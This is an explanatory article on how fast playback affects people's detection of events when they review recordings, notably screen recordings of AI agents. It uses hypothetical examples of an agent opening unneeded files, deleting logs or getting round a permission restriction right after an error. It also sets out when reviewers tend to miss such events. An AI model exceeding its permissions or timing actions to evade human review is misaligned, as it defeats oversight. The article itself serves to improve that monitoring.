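# Detection accuracy when recorded footage is reviewed at accelerated playback speed

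## What faster playback changes and how detection is scored

People who review long recordings, such as surveillance footage, lectures or medical video, often play them faster than real time. Playback speed is the number of seconds of recording that pass in one second of viewing, written 1x, 2x, 4x and so on. Suppose a reviewer has an eight-hour screen recording of an AI agent, a program that operates a computer by itself, clicking, typing and opening files. Watching it takes a full working day at 1x but only two hours at 4x. What share of the things that matter in the recording will the reviewer miss at the faster speed?

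An event here is something in the recording that the reviewer should notice, with a start and an end. For example, the agent might open a file it had no reason to open, or an error message might appear for a second. At 4x, every event stays on the screen for a quarter of its real duration. How much the reviewer misses also depends on how the player speeds up the footage, how misses are counted, and what the reviewer is trying to do.

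### How players speed up video and sound

The simplest way to speed up playback is to show the same frames faster. Most digital video runs at 24 to 30 frames per second, and a player can double the speed by showing 50 to 60. Every frame still appears, but for half as long. The display limits how fast frames can be shown. *Fast-Forward Video Visualization* (Kurzhals, 2012), a thesis on reviewing surveillance footage, put that limit at 50 to 60 frames per second for many monitors and televisions. A display that refreshes 120 times per second can show every frame of footage recorded at 30 frames per second at up to 4x speed.

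Past that limit the player has to leave something out. Frame skipping shows only every Nth frame. Kurzhals's version, built for footage at 25 frames per second, shows each image for 40 milliseconds. At 4x, each recorded frame adds 10 milliseconds to a running total, and when the total reaches 40 the player shows the current frame and starts counting again. One frame in four appears, as sharp as the original. An event that falls wholly within the three dropped frames, about an eighth of a second, never appears on the screen. Frame skipping also breaks up motion, so objects jump from one position to the next. Kurzhals connects this with change blindness, people's failure to notice even large changes in a scene when something interrupts their view of it.

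Blending uses every frame, averaging each group into a single image, like a long exposure in photography. Moving objects leave a blur that shows which way they are going, but the image is less sharp. At 4x, something visible in only one frame appears at a quarter of its strength, mixed with three frames that do not contain it. In a screen recording, scrolling text would become several overlapping lines. In *Evaluation of Fast-Forward Video Visualization*, Hoferlin, Kurzhals and colleagues (2012) hypothesized that frame skipping helps viewers identify objects and blending helps them perceive motion, but that neither does both. In their test, however, frame skipping did reasonably well on both counts.

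Playback speed is easily confused with frame rate, the number of images recorded or shown per second. According to the help page *How to speed up / slow down a video*, the free video-processing program FFmpeg speeds up a video by multiplying each frame's timestamp, by 0.25 for 4x, and drops frames to fit unless the user raises the output frame rate. The page's example turns a recording at 4 frames per second into a 4x video at 16 frames per second, with every frame kept. Keeping every frame of a 60-frame-per-second recording at 4x would require 240 frames per second, more than most monitors can show. A recording played at 4x may therefore lose three quarters of its frames or none.

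That does not make the 4-frame recording the better record, because its images are a quarter of a second apart at every playback speed, including 1x, and anything that appeared and disappeared between two images was not recorded. Some agent screen recordings are sequences of screenshots with much longer gaps. If the software saved one screenshot every three seconds and the reviewer pages through ten of them a second, the playback speed is 30x, even though it may feel slow.

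Simply speeding up a soundtrack to 2x doubles every frequency, so voices rise by an octave and become harder to understand. Arons's *Techniques, Perception, and Applications of Time-Compressed Speech* reviews ways to avoid this. The basic method cuts the sound into short segments, discards some (half of the sound at 2x), and joins the rest at their original pitch. Each kept segment should last at least one cycle of the speaker's pitch, roughly 15 milliseconds, but less than a single speech sound. Crude joins produce a burbling distortion. A better method, synchronized overlap-add, slides each new segment along the end of the previous one until the two waveforms match best, then averages the overlap. In effect, this removes repeated cycles of the voice, which listeners don't need. Software can also remove pauses and leave the words intact, but many people find speech without pauses exhausting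 to listen to.

Web browsers correct the pitch by default, according to MDN's *HTMLMediaElement*, a reference page for web developers. MDN's *Web Audio playbackRate explained* states that most browsers mute the sound below 0.5x and above 4x while the picture keeps playing. A reviewer who plays a narrated recording at 8x in such a browser hears none of the narration.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

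The hit rate is the share of real events that the reviewer reports, and the miss rate is the share the reviewer doesn't report, so a hit rate of 80% means a miss rate of 20%. The false alarm rate is how often the reviewer reports an event where there was none. It is harder to calculate because it requires a count of the occasions on which a false alarm was possible, and continuous footage isn't naturally divided into such occasions. Kurzhals wrote a test player that checked every key press against a list of the frames in which each target was visible, which gives a count of false alarms but not a rate. To get a rate, one can divide the recording into equal segments and check whether each contains an event.

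The eight-hour recording has 480 one-minute segments. Suppose that 40 contain an event and 440 do not, and that two reviewers each mark the segments where they think they saw one. The counts are invented.

| Reviewer | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 8 | 22 | 418 | 80% | 5% |
| B | 36 | 4 | 220 | 220 | 90% | 50% |

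B has the higher hit rate, but B marked more than half of the recording, and only about one in seven of B's reports is correct. Marking all 480 segments without watching any would give a hit rate of 100%. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, calls it a surprisingly common mistake to test people only on items where the right answer is "yes" and then compute an accuracy score.

Signal detection theory separates what A and B can see from how readily they report it. Each segment gives the reviewer some evidence that an event occurred. The amount varies because attention drifts and perception is noisy, so an empty segment sometimes looks suspicious and a real event sometimes looks like nothing. The reviewer answers "yes" when the evidence passes a personal threshold, called the criterion. The hit rate depends on both sensitivity and response bias. *Calculation of signal detection theory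 measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) defines sensitivity as how well the evidence separates events from non-events, and response bias as the general tendency to answer "yes" or "no".

The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average evidence from events and the average evidence from non-events, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

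Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a proportion p of the area below it. For reviewer A, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.05) is −1.645, so d′ is 2.49. For reviewer B, z(0.90) is 1.282 and z(0.50) is 0, so d′ is 1.28. A d′ of 0 would mean that the reviewer cannot tell events from non-events. B finds more events than A but is considerably worse at telling them from non-events.

Faster playback could change either sensitivity or response bias. Suppose A watches a similar recording at 4x and can distinguish events just as well as before, but feels less sure and reports only the clearest cases. If the false alarm rate falls from 5% to 1% while d′ stays at 2.49, the hit rate drops from 80% to 56%. Someone who looked only at the hit rate would conclude that 4x hides events and slow the video down, although asking A to report doubtful cases too would have been enough. Similarly, Stanislaw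 and Todorov recount that quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their response bias has changed. Radiologists learned to go through all their images with a loose criterion and then re-examine the positive ones with a strict criterion. People reviewing footage could do the same with a fast viewing followed by a slow one.

d′ cannot be calculated when the hit rate or false-alarm rate is exactly 0 or 1, which happens easily in a test with few events. Wixted gives a standard repair for a perfect hit rate, which is to replace it with 1 − 0.5/N, where N is the number of events. A reviewer who finds ten out of ten then gets 0.95. d′ also assumes that the evidence from events and non-events follows normal curves with the same spread. This assumption can be tested with confidence ratings, but not with plain yes-or-no reports. Frame skipping gives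 a particular reason to doubt it, because some events may never reach the screen. The segments containing those events look exactly like empty ones, so the "events" include some that nobody could have seen. It is safer to publish both rates next to any d′.

### Test scores and guessing

Studies of lecture video usually test viewers afterwards instead of counting detected events. Viewers can answer some questions correctly through luck or general knowledge, so a guess-corrected score uses the results of people who never saw the video as its baseline.

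Suppose a multiple-choice test offers four answers to each question. People who watched the lecture at 1x get 80% right, people who watched at 2x get 70%, and people who never saw it get 40%. The lecture added 40 percentage points at 1x and 30 at 2x, so the faster viewers learned a quarter less from it, although their raw scores were only an eighth lower. The baseline has to come from testing people who never watched, because assuming they would score 25% by blind guessing would put the loss at 18%.

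A formula with a similar name is used for yes-or-no tasks. Wixted lists (hit rate − false alarm rate) / (1 − false alarm rate) as recognition "corrected for guessing". It gives reviewers A and B almost the same score, 0.79 and 0.80, although A's d′ is much higher. The measures disagree because the formula assumes that a reviewer either detects an event outright or detects nothing and guesses. Wixted objects that people report many degrees of confidence, which is hard to explain if detection is all-or-nothing. Comparison with people who never watched is the sensible correction for comprehension tests, but d′ and the hit and false alarm rates are more informative for event detection.

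### Four review tasks

"Reviewing a recording" can mean at least four different jobs, and speed may affect each of them differently.

A reviewer may only want the gist of a recording, such as that the agent compared hotel prices and then filled in a booking form. Evidence for the gist tends to be spread over many minutes, so missing any one moment matters little.

Following an explanation is more demanding, because each step depends on the one before and the listener needs time to process the words. In *Learning in double time*, Murphy, Hoover and colleagues (2021) found little loss of comprehension when lecture videos were played at up to 2x, but a decline at higher speeds. Pictures without words may be watchable at much higher speeds. Kurihara (2011), in *CinemaGazer*, used this difference to design a system for watching films at very high speed, which plays passages without speech or subtitles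 much faster than passages with them.

In a search task, the reviewer knows what the target looks like and can ignore nearly everything else. For example, the reviewer might want to find every time the agent opened an email program. The main concerns are whether the target stays visible long enough and how closely other things resemble it. Hit rates, false alarm rates and d′ suit this task well because people can agree beforehand on what counts as an event.

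Accelerated review is hardest to trust when the task is to notice something unexpected, such as an agent deleting a log file when nobody had put log files on the list of things to watch for. To catch this, the reviewer has to compare what is on the screen with what the agent should be doing, and faster playback leaves less time for that comparison. This task is also hard to score. Testers can use planted events (known events inserted into test footage), but once reviewers have found one or two, they start looking for more, and the task becomes a search for a known target. When a reviewer reports something odd that nobody planted, someone has to check the recording at 1x to decide whether it was a false alarm or a real find.

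## Working out which events remain visible at a given speed

An event that lasts d seconds stays on the screen for d/s seconds at playback speed s. A reviewer who knows roughly how long the important events last can therefore work out this exposure time before watching the footage. To keep an event on the screen for at least t seconds, the speed must be no higher than d/t.

The table gives exposure times for events of four lengths. The number in brackets is how many frames of each event appear if the footage was recorded at 30 frames per second and the player skips frames to keep displaying 30 per second.

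| Real duration | 1x | 2x | 4x | 8x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.5 s (15) | 0.25 s (7 or 8) | 0.125 s (3 or 4) | 0.06 s (1 or 2) |
| 1.5 s | 1.5 s (45) | 0.75 s (22 or 23) | 0.375 s (11 or 12) | 0.19 s (5 or 6) |
| 6 s | 6 s (180) | 3 s (90) | 1.5 s (45) | 0.75 s (22 or 23) |
| 12 s | 12 s (360) | 6 s (180) | 3 s (90) | 1.5 s (45) |

Some cells have two counts because the number depends on where the event starts relative to the frames the player keeps. All four events leave at least one frame on the screen, even at 8x. At that speed, the displayed frames were recorded 8/30 of a second (0.27 seconds) apart, so only a shorter event can disappear completely. Its chance of appearing is its duration divided by the gap between displayed frames. For example, a flash lasting a tenth of a second (three frames) has a three in four chance of appearing at 4x and a three in eight chance at 8x.

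The gap between displayed frames is much wider in recordings with few frames. In *Applying psychological science to the CCTV review process*, a review for the British Home Office, Hillstrom, Hope and Nee (2008) noted that surveillance footage often has too few frames per second and that what the reviewer is looking for may appear only briefly. An agent recording with one screenshot every three seconds captures a half-second event one time in six and a 1.5-second event half the time. If the player then shows only every fourth screenshot, the gap grows to 12 seconds, and even a six-second event is missed half the time.

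Sparse recordings also make exposure all-or-nothing. A screenshot that captures the half-second event represents three seconds of recording, so at 4x the event stays on screen for 0.75 seconds instead of 0.125. The average across such events is still 0.125 seconds, because five out of six are never captured and so don't appear at any speed.

### The equivalence rule

If exposure time were the only thing that mattered, a 6-second event at 4x and a 12-second event at 8x would both be as hard to spot as a 1.5-second event at 1x. The hit rate for an event of duration d at speed s would be h(d/s), where h(t) is the hit rate at 1x for an event of duration t. Under this equivalence rule, a tester could measure the hit rate for short and long events at normal speed, draw a single curve, and read off the hit rate for agent recordings at any other speed.

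The loss of accuracy at higher speeds would then depend on how detection changes with the time an event stays on screen. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on long watches, people detect more signals when the signals last longer, but the gains shrink and stop at about four seconds. If that figure applied to a recording, a 12-second event could be played at up to 3x with almost no loss, and a 6-second event at up to 1.5x. A half-second event is already in the range where detection falls steeply as duration shortens, so any increase above 1x would cause viewers to miss more of these events.

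The four-second figure comes from simple signals, so events that the reviewer has to read need a separate estimate. A reviewer who reads four words a second needs three seconds for a twelve-word error message. At 4x, the message would have to stay on screen for 12 seconds of the recording.

The rule's weakness is that playback speed changes more than exposure time. At 4x, everything else on the screen moves four times as fast, four times as many things happen per minute, the pauses between them shrink to a quarter of their length, and the session ends sooner. Someone watching a 1.5-second event at 1x experiences none of these changes.

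### Events that nobody expects

People who are concentrating on one thing often fail to notice something else in plain view. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, and it is probably the closest laboratory equivalent of missing an agent's unexpected action. Faster playback shows the unexpected thing for less time, which should make it easier to miss. But it also makes the thing move faster, and fast movement may attract attention, since a fast-moving animal may be a threat and people notice abrupt changes in a scene much more readily than gradual ones.

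Kreitz, Furley and Memmert (2015), in *Inattentional blindness is influenced by exposure time not motion speed*, tested these two competing predictions. Participants watched four red and four blue letters drift around a window for eight seconds and counted how often the red ones touched or crossed a line through the middle. After ten ordinary trials, a light grey cross also drifted across the window. The researchers scored participants as having noticed the cross only if they reported it and got at least two of its position, colour and shape right.

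In the first experiment, with 95 people, the cross moved across the display in either 4 or 1.8 seconds, while the letters moved at the same speed in both conditions. Participants were 1.58 times as likely to notice the slow cross. The test statistics imply that about 65% noticed the slow cross and 41% the fast one. In the second experiment, with 90 people, the fast cross took 1.6 seconds, so that both crosses differed from the letters' speed by the same factor. About 70% noticed the slow cross, which again took 4 seconds, and 49% noticed the fast one.

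These two experiments could not separate the effects of exposure time and speed, because the slow cross was also visible for longer. In the third, with 89 people, the cross was visible for 3.5 seconds in both conditions. It either moved across the window once or went across and back at twice the speed. The noticing rates were 73.8% for the slow cross and 74.5% for the fast one, so noticing depended on exposure time rather than motion speed.

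The effect was clearest when participants did not expect the cross. When the cross appeared again a few trials later, questions about the first one had put them on guard, and neither of the first two experiments showed a significant difference between slow and fast speeds. When participants stopped counting and simply watched, nearly everyone saw it at either speed. Exposures of 1.6 to 4 seconds were ample for seeing the cross, but the shorter ones reduced the chance that participants would happen to attend to it.

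A much larger study, *The visible gorilla* (Wallisch, Mackey and colleagues, 2023), seems to contradict this. It tested 4,493 people in three experiments. In one, participants counted how often white dots crossed a line while a black triangle unexpectedly moved across the display. At the slowest speed, which was close to that of the dots, the triangle was visible for six seconds and 21% of participants noticed it. At eight times that speed, it was visible for only 0.75 seconds, yet 75% noticed it. Another experiment used objects slower and faster than the dots. When the object's colour differed from that of the counted dots, each doubling of its speed above theirs raised the share of participants who noticed it by about 11 percentage points.

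Wallisch and colleagues attribute the conflict to relative speed. The fast cross in the earlier study moved at most 1.6 times as fast as the letters, and extra speed made little difference in their own data until the object moved about twice as fast as its surroundings.

Fast playback speeds up everything on screen equally, so an unexpected object at 8x moves no faster relative to its surroundings than it does at 1x. It is visible for less time but doesn't stand out any more, so the results of Kreitz and colleagues are the better guide. Those results may be too favourable, because their letters kept the same speed throughout, whereas a reviewer at 4x also has to follow the main activity at 4x. Very slow changes are probably an exception. For example, if a disk fills up over ten minutes, the movement of the bar on the screen is hard to see at 1x but visible at 8x.

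Wood and Simons (2019), in *Now or never*, raise a different problem for the rule. They kept the unexpected object's speed constant and varied how much of its path was visible, which changed only how long it was visible and where it appeared and disappeared. Among 756 participants, 41% noticed the object when it was visible for 1.5 seconds, 43% at 2.67 seconds and 49% at 5 seconds. Those who noticed it usually remembered first seeing it near where it appeared. In another experiment, with 488 people, the rates were 61.5% at 1.5 seconds and 64.9% at 5 seconds, and those who noticed the object reported its shape and colour just as accurately after the short exposure. It seems that most people who notice the object do so within 1.5 seconds, and that those who don't usually miss it altogether.

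In Wood and Simons's study, cutting the exposure from 5 seconds to 1.5, as 3.3x playback would, lowered noticing by 8 percentage points, while Kreitz and colleagues found drops of more than 20 points for a smaller cut. Wood and Simons suggest that the cross in the earlier study was easier to notice late because it travelled beside the line that participants were watching. Their own data fit this explanation, though not conclusively. Their participants were watching the edges of the display, and longer exposure raised noticing from 41% to 54% when the object appeared at an edge, but only from 41% to 45% when it appeared near the middle. Extra seconds on the screen may therefore help mainly with events close to where the reviewer is looking.

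Whether reviewers notice a new object away from where they are looking depends a lot on whether its appearance catches their attention. The object appears only once at any playback speed, but its appearance attracts attention less effectively when other things change at the same time, and at 4x, four times as many changes occur each second.

Response bias also affects all of these rates. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* found that people tend to deny having seen unexpected shapes flashed for 200 milliseconds, yet retain some information about them.

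### Recognizing what flashes past

At 8x, a half-second event is on screen for only 63 milliseconds, and viewers may not be able to recognize anything in so short a time. Experimenters study this with rapid sequences of pictures, in which each picture immediately replaces the one before. The new picture interrupts the viewer's processing of the old one, an effect called masking, so viewers have little more than the exposure time to recognize each picture.

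*Opinion on the event-related potential signature of automatic detection of violated regularity* summarizes experiments in which the psychologist Mary Potter described a scene to participants and then showed them a sequence of pictures. They detected the scene more often than chance, even at 113 milliseconds per picture. Hagmann and Potter later found above-chance detection below 80 milliseconds in sequences of six pictures, although participants learned what to look for only after the sequence ended. The limit is lower for faces. In *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes*, 17 people judged whether a sequence of 11 pictures contained a face, and did better than chance at 17 milliseconds per picture.

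By this measure, every event in the table could be recognized at 8x, but "better than chance" is a low standard. A reviewer with a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 50% would meet it, even though their judgments would be almost useless.

The pictures were also easier than most footage. Hagmann and Potter's participants could not reliably detect pictures at 80 milliseconds when only the coarse light and dark areas remained, so fine detail matters. In a screen recording, a single word in a small font may distinguish a harmful action from a harmless one. Clutter, such as five open windows on a desktop, also makes detection harder. *Attention in natural scenes* reports that rapid recognition gets worse when a picture contains several foreground objects or when viewers must process many pictures at once.

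An event's visibility also depends on what appears after it. Without a mask, an image persists briefly in the visual system after it disappears. *Exploring website gist through rapid serial visual presentation*, which applied these methods to web pages, cites an estimate that this persistence is equivalent to about 100 milliseconds of extra exposure. A pop-up might benefit from this if it leaves a plain background, but would not if a new window full of text replaced it. Faster playback also brings the next window sooner.

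Noticing one event can also make a viewer miss the next. In an effect called the attentional blink, people who identify one target in a rapid stream often miss a second one that follows about 200 to 500 milliseconds later. *Caffeine and attentional control*, a study of older adults and people with Parkinson's disease, used a typical test of this effect. Participants saw streams of 25 letters at 5.6 letters per second. One letter in each stream was red, and in half of the streams a black X appeared after it. In one condition participants only reported whether there was an X, and in the other they also named the red letter. The X is equally visible in both conditions, so if people miss it more often in the second, it is because they had to identify the red letter.

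The attentional blink lasts half a second of viewing time, which covers two seconds of the recording at 4x and four seconds at 8x. Suppose an agent gets a "permission denied" message and, three seconds later, runs a command that gets around the restriction. At 1x, the reviewer has time to take in the message before the command appears. At 8x, the command appears 0.375 seconds after the message, which is within the blink. In general, two events can interfere once the playback speed exceeds twice the number of seconds between them in the recording.

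The equivalence rule ignores the attentional blink because it considers each event by itself. It is uncertain how often the blink causes misses in real footage, because laboratory targets last only about a tenth of a second. An event that stays on screen for a full second will still be there when the blink ends. Reviewers are most likely to miss events that are both brief and close together. In agent recordings, these may include important events, because a suspicious action often comes right after an error or a refusal.

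### More events per minute, in a shorter watch

One of the most consistent findings in vigilance research, which studies people watching for rare signals over long periods, is that viewers detect signals more slowly and less accurately when the event rate is high. The event rate is the number of events per minute, relevant or not, that the viewer has to judge. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites three studies in which this effect remained when experimenters kept targets at a constant share of events, though a smaller share might otherwise contribute to it. Fast playback raises the event rate while keeping that share constant, so if one action in fifty is suspicious at 1x, the same is true at 8x.

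*Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment similar to a test of 2x playback on a screen full of text. Twenty-four people spent 40 minutes watching a list of internet addresses and port numbers. A new row appeared at the top every 7.5 seconds for half of them and every 3.75 seconds for the rest. Participants pressed a key when an address and port in the new row matched a pair further down. The table gives the percentage of matches they detected.

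| Share of updates with a match | Update every 7.5 s | Update every 3.75 s |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 77% |
| 5% | 89% | 56% |
| Average | 89% | 66% |

Doubling the pace lowered the detection rate by 22 percentage points on average, and by 33 when matches were rare. Each condition had only six people, and the evidence that rarity made the effect worse fell just short of statistical significance. Still, the difference between the two paces is large. Exposure time alone explains it poorly, because only responses within three seconds of a match appearing counted as detections, and the new row stayed in place for longer than that at both speeds. The faster group did, however, have less time between updates to study the rows already on the screen or to rest.

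An abstract by Claypoole and colleagues, listed on ScienceGate's *high event rate* page, also reports better performance at a slower pace. Of 84 people who performed a task at either 24 or 40 events per minute, those at 24 made more correct detections and fewer false alarms. This suggests that the faster pace reduced sensitivity and did not only change response bias. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, by contrast, attributes most event-rate effects to decision bias, except at very high rates. In a simulation of controlling remotely piloted aircraft, however, people did equally well at 5 and 30 events per minute.

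If an agent takes ten actions per minute, a reviewer sees 40 per minute at 4x playback, the same rate as in the faster of Claypoole's conditions, and 80 per minute at 8x. Unlike most laboratory participants, reviewers can pause the video. Pausing when something looks odd relieves some of the pressure of the higher event rate, but only for events the reviewer has already noticed.

Faster playback does have one benefit, which is that it shortens the watch. Detection declines as a watch goes on. In the psychologist Norman Mackworth's original experiments, it fell by about 10% within half an hour and more slowly after that. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that the decline ends after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. Someone watching a one-hour recording at 1x goes through the whole decline, but at 4x the recording ends after 15 minutes. The advantage mostly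 disappears with long recordings. An eight-hour recording still takes two hours at 4x, and someone who watches surveillance footage for four hours is well past the decline at any speed.

Speed may also make the decline worse. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes an experiment by Raja Parasuraman that compared 15 and 30 sounds per minute. Hits and false alarms both fell over time at either rate, which mainly reflects growing caution. Sensitivity fell only at the faster rate, and only when listeners had to compare each sound with a remembered standard. Checking an agent's actions against what it should be doing also requires a comparison from memory. However, a later meta-analysis of 42 studies found losses of sensitivity in many kinds of task, and more recent critics argue that these apparent losses may occur because people have stopped watching.

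In the study by Sawyer and colleagues, the slower group saw 320 updates in 40 minutes, and the faster group saw the same number in its first 20 minutes. Over those updates, the slower group detected 89% of the matches and the faster group 69%, so the shorter watch made up for very little of the accuracy lost to the faster pace. Breaks are a safer way to shorten a watch because they don't change the playback speed, and Mackworth found that half an hour away from the task could reduce or eliminate the decline in detection over time.

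## Setting a speed for recordings with narration

When a recording has a narrator, speech usually limits the playback speed, because viewers can reread text while it is on screen but hear each sentence only once. Nearly all the evidence comes from lecture videos. People who watch them at 1.5x usually learn almost as much as at normal speed. The loss at 2x is larger and varies a lot between studies, and at 2.5x it is usually substantial. A reasonable starting speed for a narrated screen recording is therefore 1.5x, as long as the narrator talks at an ordinary pace and mentions everything the reviewer needs to know.

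### Lecture comprehension from 1x to 2.5x

Murphy and colleagues randomly assigned 231 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to watch two lectures at 1x, 1.5x, 2x or 2.5x, and told them not to pause or take notes. The lectures covered real estate appraisals (13 minutes) and the history of the Roman Empire (just over 14 minutes). The students answered 20 multiple-choice and true-or-false questions after each lecture, and 20 more on each at least a week later. A separate group of 123 students answered all 80 questions without seeing the lectures and got 41% right.

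The table shows the average scores. "Learning lost" is the guess-corrected loss relative to the 1x group, with that 41% as the baseline.

| Playback speed | Words per minute (two lectures) | Immediate score | Learning lost | Score a week later | Learning lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 157 and 166 | 65% | – | 59% | – |
| 1.5x | 234 and 249 | 60% | 21% | 54% | 28% |
| 2x | 314 and 332 | 62% | 12.5% | 53% | 33% |
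| 2.5x | 393 and 416 | 55% | 42% | 50% | 50% |

On the immediate test, the 1x group scored 24 points above the baseline, the 2x group 21 and the 2.5x group 14. The percentages for the later test look worse mainly because everyone had forgotten something by then, so a loss of a few points was a larger share of what remained. Murphy and colleagues found no sign that faster playback made people forget more quickly.

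Only the difference between 1x and 2.5x was statistically significant, and the others are too uncertain to rank the speeds. For example, the 1.5x group did worse than the 2x group on the first test, which is hard to explain except by chance. The experiment shows fairly clearly that 2.5x is too fast for these lectures and suggests that any loss at 1.5x or 2x is modest.

Both lectures were also short. At 2x, each took the students about seven minutes to watch, while someone reviewing a day of narrated recordings would have to keep up with fast speech for an hour or two.

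### Working out the narrator's speech rate

At 2x, a slow speaker and a fast one still have different speech rates, so it helps to convert playback speed into words per minute. The speech rates in the table are the number of words in each lecture (2,031 and 2,403) divided by its running time at each speed. For 1.5x, the paper gives lower rates of 210 and 234 words per minute, but these do not match its own word counts and running times. 2,031 words in 8 minutes and 40 seconds is 234 words per minute, and 2,403 words in 9 minutes and 38 seconds is 249.

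Murphy and colleagues cite earlier research on audio recordings in which comprehension began to decline at around 275 words per minute. *The effects of lecture speed and note‐taking on memory for educational material* uses a similar figure, 270. The two lectures reach 275 words per minute at about 1.75x and 1.65x, so the 1.5x group heard them below that rate and the 2x group heard them well above it.

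A reviewer can find the speed at which a recording reaches this limit by dividing 275 by the narrator's words per minute. The limit is 1.8x for a narrator who speaks at a typical 150 words per minute, 2.3x for a slow narrator at 120, and just under 1.4x for a fast one at 200.

Speech rate should be measured only over the time when the narrator is talking. Suppose an hour-long screen recording contains 3,200 words of narration, all spoken within 20 minutes. The speech rate is 160 words per minute, which limits playback to 1.7x. Averaging over the full hour would give 53 words per minute and a limit of 5x, which is too fast. Lectures have few long silences, so including them hardly affects the experiments, but people who narrate screen recordings often stop talking while they wait for something to load.

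The cognitive scientist Marcus Pearce writes in a 2025 ScienceAlert article that people can still make out speech at 300 or even 450 words per minute, but that how well they remember it is a harder question. Listeners have to hold the start of an explanation in working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once, while they take in the rest. When words arrive too quickly, listeners lose some of them before connecting them to anything. A reviewer may therefore understand each sentence at 2x and still lose track of why the narrator took a particular step.

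Practice may raise the limit. Murphy and colleagues mention an experiment from 1965 that trained people to understand speech at up to 475 words per minute, and they suggest that today's students have trained themselves. Of the 123 students in the comparison group, 85% said they usually watched lectures faster than 1x, most of them at 1.5x. But Pearce says it is not yet known whether regular fast viewing reduces the loss. Results from these students may not apply to a reviewer who is new to fast playback.

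### What happens when researchers pool the studies

Pearce's article describes a meta-analysis that combined the results of 24 experiments on lecture videos. The loss in test scores was very small at speeds of up to 1.5x, but moderate to large at 2x and above. In Pearce's example, a class has an average score of 75% and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 percentage points. Watching at 1.5x would lower the average by 2 points, or 0.1 standard deviations, and watching at 2.5x would lower it by 17 points, or 0.85 standard deviations.

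Huang, Du and Yang (2025), in *Facilitating or hindering learning*, pooled a smaller set of 12 papers, eight in Chinese and four in English. They report effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. Faster playback lowered retention, the memory for what the video said, by 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.58). It lowered transfer, the ability to apply the material to new problems, by 0.50 (0.25 to 0.75). With a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, about what Murphy and colleagues found, a loss of 0.41 is about 6 points.

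Huang and colleagues call the effect on transfer non-significant and conclude that faster playback does not hinder it. Both claims are hard to reconcile with their confidence interval, which includes only losses. Transfer matters because reviewers need to use what a narrator said, for instance to judge whether the agent's next action makes sense, and rarely need to repeat it.

Huang and colleagues also list every comparison separately, which helps more in choosing a speed than averages over all speeds do. The table below averages their retention results by speed, without weighting for study size, and leaves out two comparisons with no stated speed.

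| Playback speed | Comparisons | Average effect on retention (g) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1x to 1.25x | 12 | −0.28 |
| 1.33x to 1.5x | 14 | −0.39 |
| 1.8x to 2x | 7 | −0.71 |
| 2.5x | 2 | −0.85 |

The first row is probably misleading. Two of its 12 comparisons come from one experiment with speed increases of only 16% and 20%, yet their effects, −1.62 and −1.17, are among the largest in the collection. Elsewhere in their paper, Huang and colleagues say the same experiment found no significant effect on comprehension. Without that experiment, the average for the slowest group is −0.06, practically zero.

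Losses were also larger on average when the speech was faster. In nine comparisons, the faster video exceeded 275 words per minute. All nine showed a loss, and the average was −0.72. In the 24 known to be below that rate, the average was −0.26, or −0.15 without the doubtful experiment. In one study, the lecturer spoke at 193 words per minute, so the 1.5x version ran at 289, and the loss was 1.2 standard deviations. In another, schoolchildren heard a speaker who talked at 200 words per minute. They lost 0.24 standard deviations at 1.5x and 1.03 at 2x. These results come from different lectures and tests, so they cannot show that speech rate alone made the difference, but they support checking the speech rate before choosing a speed.

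The real losses may be smaller than these figures. Huang and colleagues found signs of publication bias in the retention results and warn that their average may be an overestimate, because experiments with small or no effects may have gone unpublished. The loss was still significant after a statistical adjustment for missing studies. The transfer results showed less sign of bias, but there were only 11 of them.

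### Why studies disagree about 2x

Murphy and colleagues report no significant loss at 2x, while both meta-analyses suggest that 2x can cause a real loss. These findings are compatible, because "no significant loss" means that the experiment could not distinguish any loss from chance, not that the loss was zero.

The experiment had fewer than 60 students at each speed, so it could easily miss a modest loss. The averages and spreads it reports for the immediate test are consistent with anything from a 2-point gain at 2x to an 8-point loss, which would be a third of what the 1x group learned. If the true loss were 7 points, an experiment of this size would have about a one in five chance of missing it, and a higher chance after the correction for comparing several speeds.

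The scores fit the meta-analyses reasonably well. At 2x, the students lost about 0.2 standard deviations on the immediate test and 0.4 a week later. At 2.5x, they lost 0.7 on the immediate test, close to the 0.85 in Pearce's example. Murphy and colleagues also found a loss at 2x, but it was smaller than in most of the experiments that Huang and colleagues collected.

The material also differs between studies. Huang and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1.5x made little difference to retention for an easy lesson but significantly lowered it for a difficult one. *Does the Podcast Video Playback Speed Affect Comprehension for Novel Curriculum Delivery?* (2018) describes a randomized trial in which 54 medical students watched two videos on subjects that were new to them. Those who watched the first video at 1.5x did significantly worse on the quiz than those who watched it at 1x, but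 the difference for the second video was not significant. A reviewer who knows the software being demonstrated can probably watch faster than one who is seeing it for the first time.

*The Effect of Playback Speed and Distractions on the Comprehension of Audio* (Chen, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports four experiments in which speeds of up to 2.5x did not impair test scores. Phone calls, text messages and email notifications made no difference at 1x or 2x either. The researchers still advise against going above 2x, which is sensible because the two meta-analyses and the earlier experiment by Murphy and colleagues all point to a loss at 2.5x.

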